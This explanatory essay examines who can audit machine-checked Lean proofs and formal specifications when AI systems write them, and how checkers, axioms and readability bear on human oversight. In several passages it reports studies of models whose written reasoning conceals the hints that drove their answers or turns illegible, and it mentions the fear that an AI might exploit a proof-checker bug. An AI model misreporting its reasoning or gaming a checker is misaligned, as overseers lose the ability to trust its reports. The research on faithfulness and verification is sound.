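# Who can audit formal reasoning traces when explanations are faithful but hard to read

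## Faithful, readable and auditable explanations

A formal reasoning trace is a record of reasoning written in a language with exact rules, so that a computer program can check each step. Machine-checked mathematical proofs are the best-known kind. Engineers also use such languages to specify how a robot may move or to state conditions that must hold whenever a program runs. These records matter more now because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write proofs and programs faster than people can read them. A computer can check a trace of almost any length, but the person responsible for the result may be able to do very little with it.

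A single rule for a delivery robot is enough to show the problem. In English:

> Whenever a person is in front of the robot, the robot is standing still one second later.

Temporal logic, a branch of logic with symbols for "always" and "next", shortens this to one line:

`G (person → X still)`

Here G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and X means "one step later", with steps of one second. In Lean, a language in which people write mathematics for a machine to check, the rule looks like this:

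```lean
def Safe (person still : Nat → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, person t → still (t + 1)
```

`Nat` supplies the seconds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∀ means "for every".

The three versions express nearly the same requirement. The English is ambiguous, since "one second later" could mean at the one-second mark or from then on. The two formal versions remove the ambiguity: the robot must be still at the one-second mark, and it may move again a second later if the person has gone. But a small change in exact notation can greatly change the meaning. If the arrow were replaced with ∧, the sign for "and", the formula would require somebody to stand in front of the robot at every moment. Readers who know the notation can see this, but to everyone else the original and the altered formula look about equally authoritative.

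### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports the reasoning or rules that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) built on earlier work to give AI research its standard statement of this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg drew it because they thought other researchers kept confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this might be the worst case, presumably worse than an explanation nobody believes.

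Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. For example, they erase the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such methods, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be perfectly faithful and called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

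Formal traces only partly avoid this difficulty. A Lean proof records exactly the steps that lead from the assumptions to the theorem, but not what happened inside the neural network that wrote it. The same limit applies to Faithful CoT, a technique in which a language model translates a question into a short program, which is then run to produce the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this technique as faithful by construction. The program does show how the answer was produced, but not why the model chose that translation. The technique also doesn't help with questions that can't readily be translated into symbols.

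### Four combinations

Faithfulness and readability vary separately, so an explanation can have both, either or neither.

A Faithful CoT program for a simple sum is both faithful and readable. When a user asks for the change from a twenty-pound note after buying three items at four pounds each, the model writes two lines of arithmetic, the computer runs them, and any adult can follow the calculation.

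Much of what language models write about their own reasoning is easy to read but unfaithful. Many models produce a "chain of thought", working written in ordinary language, before they answer. Young gave 12 such models multiple-choice questions containing hints, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. When a hint changed the model's choice, the written reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. These rates are approximate, since Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the spread between models is far wider. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related gap by measuring the internal activity of two large models. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from this activity long before the written reasoning gave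 any sign of it, while the models went on producing text that looked like deliberation. On hard questions with several steps, the working looked much more genuine.

Prose can also misreport a formal proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the wrong version gives −1 and the original gives 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the bad proof into Lean, it returned a proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted. A reader who assumes the English describes what Lean checked would have a clear but false account of the proof.

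Conversely, a proof can record everything and be too long for anyone to read through. In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading one line a second without stopping would take about 150 days.

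Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights words to explain each of its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlighted punctuation means nothing to the reader and has no connection with how the model worked. People would still do better with this system than without it, because they would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. So a study can show that an explanation helps its users without showing that it is faithful.

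Real cases are harder to classify. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* describes models that fill their reasoning with random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters, then give a coherent answer. The illegible text may have contributed to the answer, but a human reader can't tell whether it did.

### Readable to whom, and for what

Jacovi and Goldberg listed readability as a separate quality from both faithfulness and plausibility, but whether an explanation is readable depends on who is reading it. An explanation is intelligible when a stated kind of reader can use it correctly for a stated task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines two scores in terms of the person who asked the question. Legibility measures whether that person could follow the model's working, and coverage measures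 whether the working contains all the reasoning they would need to reach the same answer. If the working is in a language the user does not know, it scores zero for legibility but can still get full marks for coverage, provided an expert who translated it would find every step there.

A model's legibility rating can depend on who judges it. Emmons and colleagues used another AI as the judge, and it gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 99.2% for legibility. But *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* names R1 among the models that frequently produce gibberish, and in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) human participants rated its raw reasoning traces the least interpretable of four kinds. Some of the gap probably comes from the samples, since Emmons and colleagues scored only reasoning that had led to a correct answer.

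Expertise in the wrong subject does not help much either. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who hand over a model with a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained it. The clinician or road-safety manager who will act on the model wants to know what would happen if somebody intervened, and whether the data hold up in all conditions. The list answers neither question. The same problem arises in formal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote a formula from the robotics literature with a clause meaning that y falls below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. Anybody can understand that in words, but knowing whether it keeps a vehicle out of danger takes knowledge of the vehicle. Siu and colleagues complain that researchers often call such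 formulas interpretable without testing the claim, and ask "which humans are we referring to?"

The task matters as much as the reader. One common task is predicting what a system will do, which researchers test by giving people an input and an explanation and asking them to guess the output. This is easy with the robot rule, because if a person is in front at second 4, the robot will be still at second 5. Another common task is finding an error, which also requires only a single case, but the reader has to come up with it. A log showing a person in front at second 4 and the robot moving at second 5 would prove that the robot broke the rule.

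Deciding whether to approve the rule is harder, because everything it permits must be acceptable. The rule permits a robot to run into somebody half a second after they step out, as long as it has stopped by the full second. It also permits a robot that never moves and so never delivers anything. A reader who gets every prediction right can still overlook both of these behaviours.

### Specifications, verification and validation

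In the Lean example the definition of `Safe` is a specification, a formal statement of what a system must do. (In mathematics the specification is the statement of the theorem.) A proof that some robot meets it can be very short. Suppose the controller makes the robot stand still at each second exactly when a person was in front of it one second before:

```lean
theorem careful_robot (person still : Nat → Prop)
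    (h : ∀ t, still (t + 1) ↔ person t) :
    Safe person still :=
  fun t hp => (h t).mpr hp
```

The line labelled `h` is the assumption about the controller, and the last line is the proof. Lean, like Rocq and Isabelle, is a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them by machine. When Lean accepts the theorem, it has verified that the robot in the assumption meets the specification. Validation means checking that the specification is what people wanted. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) makes the same distinction and concludes that scientists and engineers will still need to be able to read formal statements, however good automation gets. The robot that hits people within the first second passes verification, and only validation can catch the problem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) points out that a proof checker cannot detect a mistake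 in the specification. The assumption needs the same scrutiny. If the real robot's camera misses people in dark clothing, `h` is false of that robot, and the theorem is still true but does not apply to it.

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) used AI agents to build and verify a small computer system, from software down to chip design. Hickey reduces the human share of the review to two questions: did the proof check, and is the statement the intended one? The first is answered by machine, but Hickey warns that the second is awkward because formal statements, like code, are hard to read.

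Auditing a formal trace involves several jobs. A proof assistant's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each proof, checks the steps without help. People may also want to understand the argument, which the kernel's verdict does not explain. Someone must also compare the formal statement with what it was intended to mean, whether it is a theorem, a robot's rule in temporal logic, or an assertion (a condition that must hold at some point in a program). Where no proof covers the code, a reviewer has to read the code itself. A person who can do none of this in the original depends on an explanation in ordinary language, from the system or from a second AI acting as translator or auditor, and must again ask whether that explanation is faithful.

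### Two claims about oversight

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that once a sound kernel has accepted a proof, people do not need to read it to know that it is valid. They disagree about what people still need to read and how many people can do that reading.

One side holds that formal traces widen oversight. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that simple, reliable hardware can check proofs easily, and that an inspector would not need to trust or understand the AI that wrote them. People would control the specifications, with AI help, and the hardware would run only programs that came with a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, offers a "wild guess" that a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs about large programs, and expects AI to remove that bottleneck so that engineers can stop reviewing AI-written code by eye. *Formally Verified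 Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) argues that in law and regulation, outsiders can rerun and challenge a machine-checkable certificate but can only accept or reject a black box's advice.

The other side argues that formal traces narrow oversight because few people can read them. In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading it, doubting it, simplifying it and teaching it, and that long mechanical proofs would never get such readers. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, revive the argument with measurements of ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. A person had to read only 0.263% of the Lean by size to judge whether the theorems meant what they should. But that portion introduced 218 definitions of its own in place of the standard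 ones, and judging one disputed result of 223 lines would require a specialist in von Neumann algebras, a branch of advanced analysis, who was also fluent in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi count very few such people and see no reason why faster proof-writing should produce more of them.

Some writers partly agree with both views. Kleppmann grants that reading a specification takes expertise, but still sees progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof. Donaldson, who learned Lean with an AI's help, suspects that relying on AI at every difficulty speeds up the work but harms long-term understanding. Donaldson expects fewer people with deep expertise and many more "who know enough to be effective".

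## What a proof checker settles without a human reader

Checking the steps is the part of an audit that people can hand over almost entirely. Lean does it in stages, and a very small theorem is enough to show them:

```lean
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

In Lean, the proof script `by decide` proves the statement `2 + 2 = 4`. It runs a tactic, a small program that builds proofs. *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture, shows that this tactic builds the proof term `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`. A proof term is an expression in Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the language people type. This one means roughly "the calculation comes out true, so the statement holds". To check it, the kernel does the calculation itself and compares the result with the statement.

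The last line of the robot theorem, `fun t hp => (h t).mpr hp`, was already a proof term, and it is short enough to check by hand as the kernel does. It takes any second `t` and a proof `hp` that a person is in front of the robot at that second. The assumption `h` works in both directions, and `.mpr` selects the direction from a person being there at `t` to the robot being still at `t + 1`. Applying it to `hp` gives a proof that the robot is still at `t + 1`, which is what `Safe` requires, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had typed `.mp`, which selects the other direction, the kernel would have rejected the theorem, because `.mp` must be applied to a proof that the robot is still and `hp` is a proof about a person.

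The kernel checks a proof term the same way no matter who or what wrote it. According to the Lean Language Reference, bugs in tactics don't threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. The same applies to proofs written by a language model. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same design. The kernel can also be small. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* puts Lean's at a couple of thousand lines. According to *What is the kernel?*, outsiders can write their own version and use it to check Lean's proofs independently.

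### Axioms

A proof can also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any that come in through earlier theorems. The robot theorem has none. This one has three:

```lean
theorem person_or_clear (person : Nat → Prop) (t : Nat) :
    person t ∨ ¬ person t := by
  by_cases h : person t
  · exact Or.inl h
  · exact Or.inr h

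#print axioms person_or_clear
-- 'person_or_clear' depends on axioms:
--   [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", so the theorem is that at any second a person either is or isn't in front of the robot. The script deals with the two cases in turn. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) gives the same list for the general form of this theorem.

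These are Lean's standard axioms, and ordinary mathematics uses them freely. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as equal after grouping them.

Any other name on the list needs explaining. Authors can write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished, and it appears as `sorryAx`. They can also declare their own axioms, including false ones, and Lean cannot check whether these are consistent. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference has an example that assumes a falsehood and then proves that 2 = 5.

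*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) formalizes only the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with an enormous proof. It fills in for the missing proofs with an axiom called `omitted`, which proves anything. Lean would accept a "proof" of the whole classification that used this axiom, but `omitted` would appear in the proof's list of axioms. Someone who can't read Lean can still learn to run the command that prints this list and check whether it contains anything besides the three standard names.

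### The checking set-up

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The least strict is a pair of blue ticks that the editor shows once Lean has accepted a theorem. The ticks appear even if the proof relies on an unfinished earlier theorem. The next check, `#print axioms`, catches this. The strictest check is for proofs whose author may be trying to cheat, among which the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

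For that check, someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file, which contains the statement and leaves the proof blank. The AI then submits a file with the proof filled in. A tool called comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage. It confirms that the statement and every definition it depends on match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several separately written kernels accept the proof. People must still trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox and the challenge file, and they must trust that the kernels don't all share a bug.

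Two independent proof checkers can share a bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes a Lean proof by Ramana Kumar that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The invalid proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. Paulson knows of no case in which a second checker has caught an unsound proof that the first one missed, and he thinks storing complete proofs for them to check wastes memory. He prefers an older design in which only a protected part of the program can create theorems, so no stored proof is needed. Without a stored proof, however, outsiders would have to rerun the original software and trust it.

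*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The argument is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, and it also assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. But it does rule out ordinary programming mistakes in con-leche. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that verifying parts of another checker exposed a soundness bug. Much of this work responds to the fear that an AI might look for a kernel bug when it can't find a proof. When Breitner wrote *Riemann con leche* (2026), he had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to.

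In November 2026 these tools were used to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, several checkers had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that nanoda took less than 28 minutes to check the proof. Claude also wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run the checks, but the official kernel and nanoda have other authors.

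Running the checks can still take more than a laptop. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, describes how Anthropic asked the post's author to look at the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic then lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. So the company whose work was under review supplied the equipment for the review. De Moura warns that the current way of using outside checkers will not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

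### Statements and the definitions beneath them

The kernel checks only the formal theorem and its proof, and an accompanying paper may contain a different theorem or a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not follow the argument in its written proof. According to the Xena post, about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

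Even a one-line statement can go wrong. The Xena post gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem which amounts to this:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets the variables be any numbers in ℕ is false, because Lean's ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though a sound kernel would never accept a proof of it. A mathematician who knows Lean would see the problem at once. Mathlib's maintainers have already checked correct statements of some famous theorems and conjectures, including this one and the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody needs to repeat that work. For anything else, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* requires a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim.

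The classification of finite simple groups shows how much work reading a proof can be. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller pieces. The theorem lists all the finite ones: cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups, sixteen infinite families of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

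The company Axiom Math published a Lean version in October 2026. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. The formal statement takes up only a few lines, but according to the Xena post, the file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Around 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that determine what the theorem means. The proof is about 7,700 times as long, but the definitions are still a lot of dense mathematics to read, and the post's author had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups.

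The author thought the strongest evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom had managed to prove it. This is good evidence against some mistakes, such as a definition that left the largest sporadic group, the Monster, off the list. The theorem would then be false, and the proof should have failed. It is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. If "Lie type" accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the kernel would still accept the proof.

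### The case for reading only the statement

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that formal proofs make oversight easier by reducing what people have to check. Hardly anybody can audit a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, but the statement is short. If Lean checks the proof, a person only has to understand "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions" and decide whether the Lean statement is faithful to the theorem. Miranda thinks this matters more as AI arguments get beyond what experts can review informally. People already skim generated text they can't keep up with, and a formal proof gives them something smaller to read properly.

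Some evidence suggests that proof checkers open up mathematics to more people. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which researchers can't check every result they use, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can build on a stranger's work. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes the Equational Theories Project, in which mathematicians, amateurs and automated provers settled 22,028,942 possible implications between algebraic laws. Lean checked every result, so nobody had to judge the contributors.

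Others want to extend this to AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model.

Miranda's argument works best for a theorem like Fermat's, where the definitions are old and familiar. With software, the proof may be about a simplified copy of the program, or a badly chosen definition may make the claim trivial. With a robot, someone has to decide how much of the world the theorem should include. A theorem about the controller alone is short to state but leaves out the camera, the brakes and the wet floor. Adding them makes the theorem more useful but its statement longer, until reading it is as hard as the code review it was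 meant to replace. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made the related objection that a proof about a program concerns an abstract object and can't guarantee what a physical machine will do.

Miranda concedes that a valid proof of the wrong statement is "worse than no proof at all", and that people who don't understand the formalisation can't do the job that remains. But Miranda also thinks that most of what people care about, even love, can in principle be formalised. That is a much bolder claim than the one about Fermat, and the essay gives no worked example.

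### The surveyability dispute

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979, with programs in mind, that proofs need readers. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They saw little reason to believe a proof that nobody would read. They also argued that people's requirements start out informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal specification must be informal too.

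That last point still stands, and it describes the work that Miranda leaves to people. The argument about readers has held up less well. The classification had decades of the attention that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a proof needed, and Axiom still found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to take a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Most of the other problems were minor. The classification theorem turned out to be true, as mathematicians had believed, but some of the published arguments for it were wrong.

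The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different worry in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had recently proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. Tymoczko held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. He argued that this proof wasn't surveyable, so accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. He compared this to Martian mathematicians accepting "Simon says" as a step in a proof, where Simon is a brilliant colleague, although there may be better reasons to trust a computer.

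Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that mathematicians had always relied on experience when they trusted a long calculation, including one done by hand.

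Teller's reply fits Lean well. A chatbot that announces a theorem without a proof is in Simon's position. If it supplies a Lean proof, others can check the proof with software the chatbot didn't write. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq, then called Coq. A general-purpose kernel checked the whole argument, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to special programs.

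But surveying a proof also used to show people why the theorem was true, which a kernel doesn't do. Some mathematicians complain that AI-written proofs teach them nothing. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) has been writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein's checks of the Lean code had all passed by 21 November, a day after the code's release, but the draft guide of 22 November was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not fully prove.

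## How well people read and judge proofs

People read proofs for two reasons: to find out whether an argument is valid, and to understand it. A kernel does only the first. A human reader can also do one without the other, for instance by checking every line of a long calculation and still having no idea why it comes out as it does. Researchers in mathematics education test the two skills separately. (They call the first "proof validation", which has nothing to do with validating a specification.)

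A short theorem about whole numbers shows the difference: if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Here is a proof:

> Suppose n is not a multiple of 3. Then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. If n = 3k + 1, then n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1. If n = 3k + 2, then n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Either way, dividing n² by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so n² is not a multiple of 3.

To judge this valid, a reader has to check the algebra, make sure no case is missing, and see that the last sentence is enough to establish the theorem. Understanding takes more. In 2012 Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues published a model of proof comprehension with seven parts. The first three concern particular lines and the other four concern the proof as a whole:

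| What the reader understands | A question about this proof | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a multiple of 3? | 3 times a whole number |
| Logical role of statements | Why suppose that n is not a multiple of 3? | The proof shows that n² then isn't one either, which amounts to the theorem |
| Reasons for each claim | Why are there only two cases? | The only other possible remainder is 0, which would make n a multiple of 3 |
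| Main idea | What is the proof in one sentence? | The square of a number that isn't a multiple of 3 always leaves remainder 1 |
| Structure | How do the two cases fit together? | Each deals with one possible remainder |
| Use elsewhere | Does the theorem hold for 4 instead of 3? | No: 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not |
| Examples | What happens when n is 4? | 4 = 3 × 1 + 1, and 16 = 3 × 5 + 1 |

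A kernel needs nothing from the last four rows, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem does.

People may read a proof in much the same way whether they are trying to understand it or to check its validity. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to understand one proof and to assess the validity of another. Their eye movements differed negligibly between the two tasks. So watching how someone reads a proof, or asking whether they have read it, does not show whether they have understood it or assessed its validity.

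### Students and mathematicians as judges

*Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003) reports on eight undergraduates who were studying mathematics or training to teach it. Each read four student arguments meant to prove the same theorem about multiples of 3. At first, their verdicts were about as accurate as guessing. Selden and Selden concluded that students tend to look at the surface of an argument and may be less able to recognise a proof than they or their teachers realise.

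Suppose someone tries to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, and writes: "Let n = 3k. Then n² = 9k² = 3(3k²), so n² is a multiple of 3." The algebra is right and the layout looks like a proof, so a reader who checks one line at a time will find nothing wrong. But the argument starts by assuming what it should prove, that n is a multiple of 3, and so it shows only the converse.

That study covered only eight students and one theorem, but Weber (2008) describes a wider body of research that found the same weakness in mathematics students and in teachers.

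Selden and Selden contrasted their students with research mathematicians, who they thought agreed remarkably well about proofs. They wrote that a mathematician says an argument proves a theorem, not "that it proves it for Smith but possibly ..." Weber (2015) collected similar claims from other writers. However, Selden and Selden had not tested any mathematicians.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, recorded the eye movements of research mathematicians and first-year undergraduates as they judged short arguments. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth more between neighbouring lines, apparently to work out why one followed from the other. But the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was valid.

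In a larger study in 2013, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock gave 109 research mathematicians a single argument from undergraduate calculus, and the mathematicians also disagreed about whether it was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually kept their verdict even after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

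Mathematicians are fairly good at spotting outright false claims. Their disagreements tend to be about how much an author may leave the reader to fill in. Lean settles such disputes because its kernel accepts no gaps, which is an advantage over human judges, including experts as well as students.

The experiments are less informative about how experts would cope with a long proof. Inglis and Alcock's recordings gave no sign that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely, but in a survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians said they do. Weber and Mejía-Ramos also objected that the proofs in the experiment were too short to reveal how experts work. Inglis and Alcock (2018) describe the dispute and accept that research proofs are much longer than the ones they used, which first-year students had to be able to follow. Nobody has run a similar experiment on a proof anywhere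 near as long as the Riemann proof, which has 17 million lines.

### Why a complete proof can hide its idea

With Lean's library Mathlib, the theorem about multiples of 3 takes two lines:

```lean
theorem three_dvd (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n ^ 2) : 3 ∣ n :=
  Nat.Prime.dvd_of_dvd_pow Nat.prime_three h
```

The vertical bar means "divides". The second line cites two facts from the library: 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a power of a number also divides the number. The proof is complete and shorter than the English one. It also contains a useful hint that the theorem holds for every prime. But it has no cases or remainders, and anyone who wants to know why primes behave this way has to read another proof in the library.

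Writing out every step doesn't necessarily make a proof easier to read either. Pak (2014) recalls in *Improving Legibility of Natural Deduction Proofs Is Not Trivial* that readers found Whitehead and Russell's formal proofs cryptic. The mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki later gave up on full formalisation, partly because the results were so obscure. Computers made such proofs practical to check, but people still have to read them when they maintain a library or adapt an old proof to a new theorem.

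Pak works with Mizar, a proof assistant whose language is close to ordinary mathematical English. Mizar includes a tool that finds steps an author could delete without changing the checker's verdict. Mizar's developers let the author decide what to delete, because a step the checker doesn't need may be the one that gives a human reader the idea. In the English proof above, "dividing n² by 3 leaves a remainder of 1" is such a step. A checker could go directly from each formula to "not a multiple of 3", but without this step the reader would lose the best one-sentence summary of the proof.

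The order of a proof's steps also affects how easy it is to read. Pak wants as many steps as possible to come directly after a step they rely on, so that readers have less to remember. But finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every proof.

*Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025) compares Lean proofs from recent AI papers with versions Macbeth cleaned up by hand. Much of the AI-written material was irrelevant, and the proofs often seemed to underuse Lean's automatic tools. In Macbeth's version of one proof, for a 1987 competition problem about two whole numbers, the problem's equation implies that y² is at most 517. So y lies between −22 and 22, and the computer tries every case, which lets a person follow the proof without checking the cases themselves.

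Macbeth prefers proofs with a few large steps, each of which uses a standard algorithm for a clearly defined task. Humans find this style "hard to write but easy to read". Training didn't encourage the AI systems in the comparison to use it, since any proof that worked was rewarded. Those systems are nearly two years old, so the comparison doesn't show how newer models write. But training still doesn't encourage this style wherever developers reward a model only for producing proofs that the kernel accepts.

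### The dispute over unreadable AI proofs

Macbeth's talk also quoted a nightmare that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described in 2023. An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code, and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to work out what it means. The proof that arrived in November 2026 was about 17 million lines long.

Mathematicians who object to unintelligible proofs usually grant that they are correct. Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that such a proof adds little to mathematics even when it is right. His example is Math Inc.'s 200,000-line Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Viazovska had already proved the theorems, so their truth was not in doubt. Mathematicians wanted a Lean version to give them general definitions and intermediate results that they could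 reuse, and Math Inc.'s proof did not provide these.

Kontorovich calls the missing work of turning a one-off formal proof into part of a coherent library "canonization". It is slow and may change the definitions or even the theorem. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, such as Mathlib, and a layer of "Mathslop", results that people know to be true through proofs nobody has ever understood.

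Terence Tao made a related point in *Discussion*, an online thread that Buzzard started in 2025. When people look for a proof, they learn from the strategies that fail, and some of what they learn reaches the reader through their notation or the order of their argument. Tao said that a machine's proof can pass every test and still lack this "penumbra" of insight. Joseph Myers added that human authors notice when a definition is awkward to use, whereas an AI might write a thousand tidy proofs around a bad definition without reporting the problem.

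The objection became a public campaign in September 2026, when Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They wrote that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, and that other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. They said AI companies now rush to announce solutions without leaving time for a proper write-up. They feared that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

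One reply is that people can explain an AI's proof later. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that interpreting it may take "a village of mathematicians", but points out that this was already true of some human proofs. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. Nguyen thinks having more proofs than anyone can study might usefully force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

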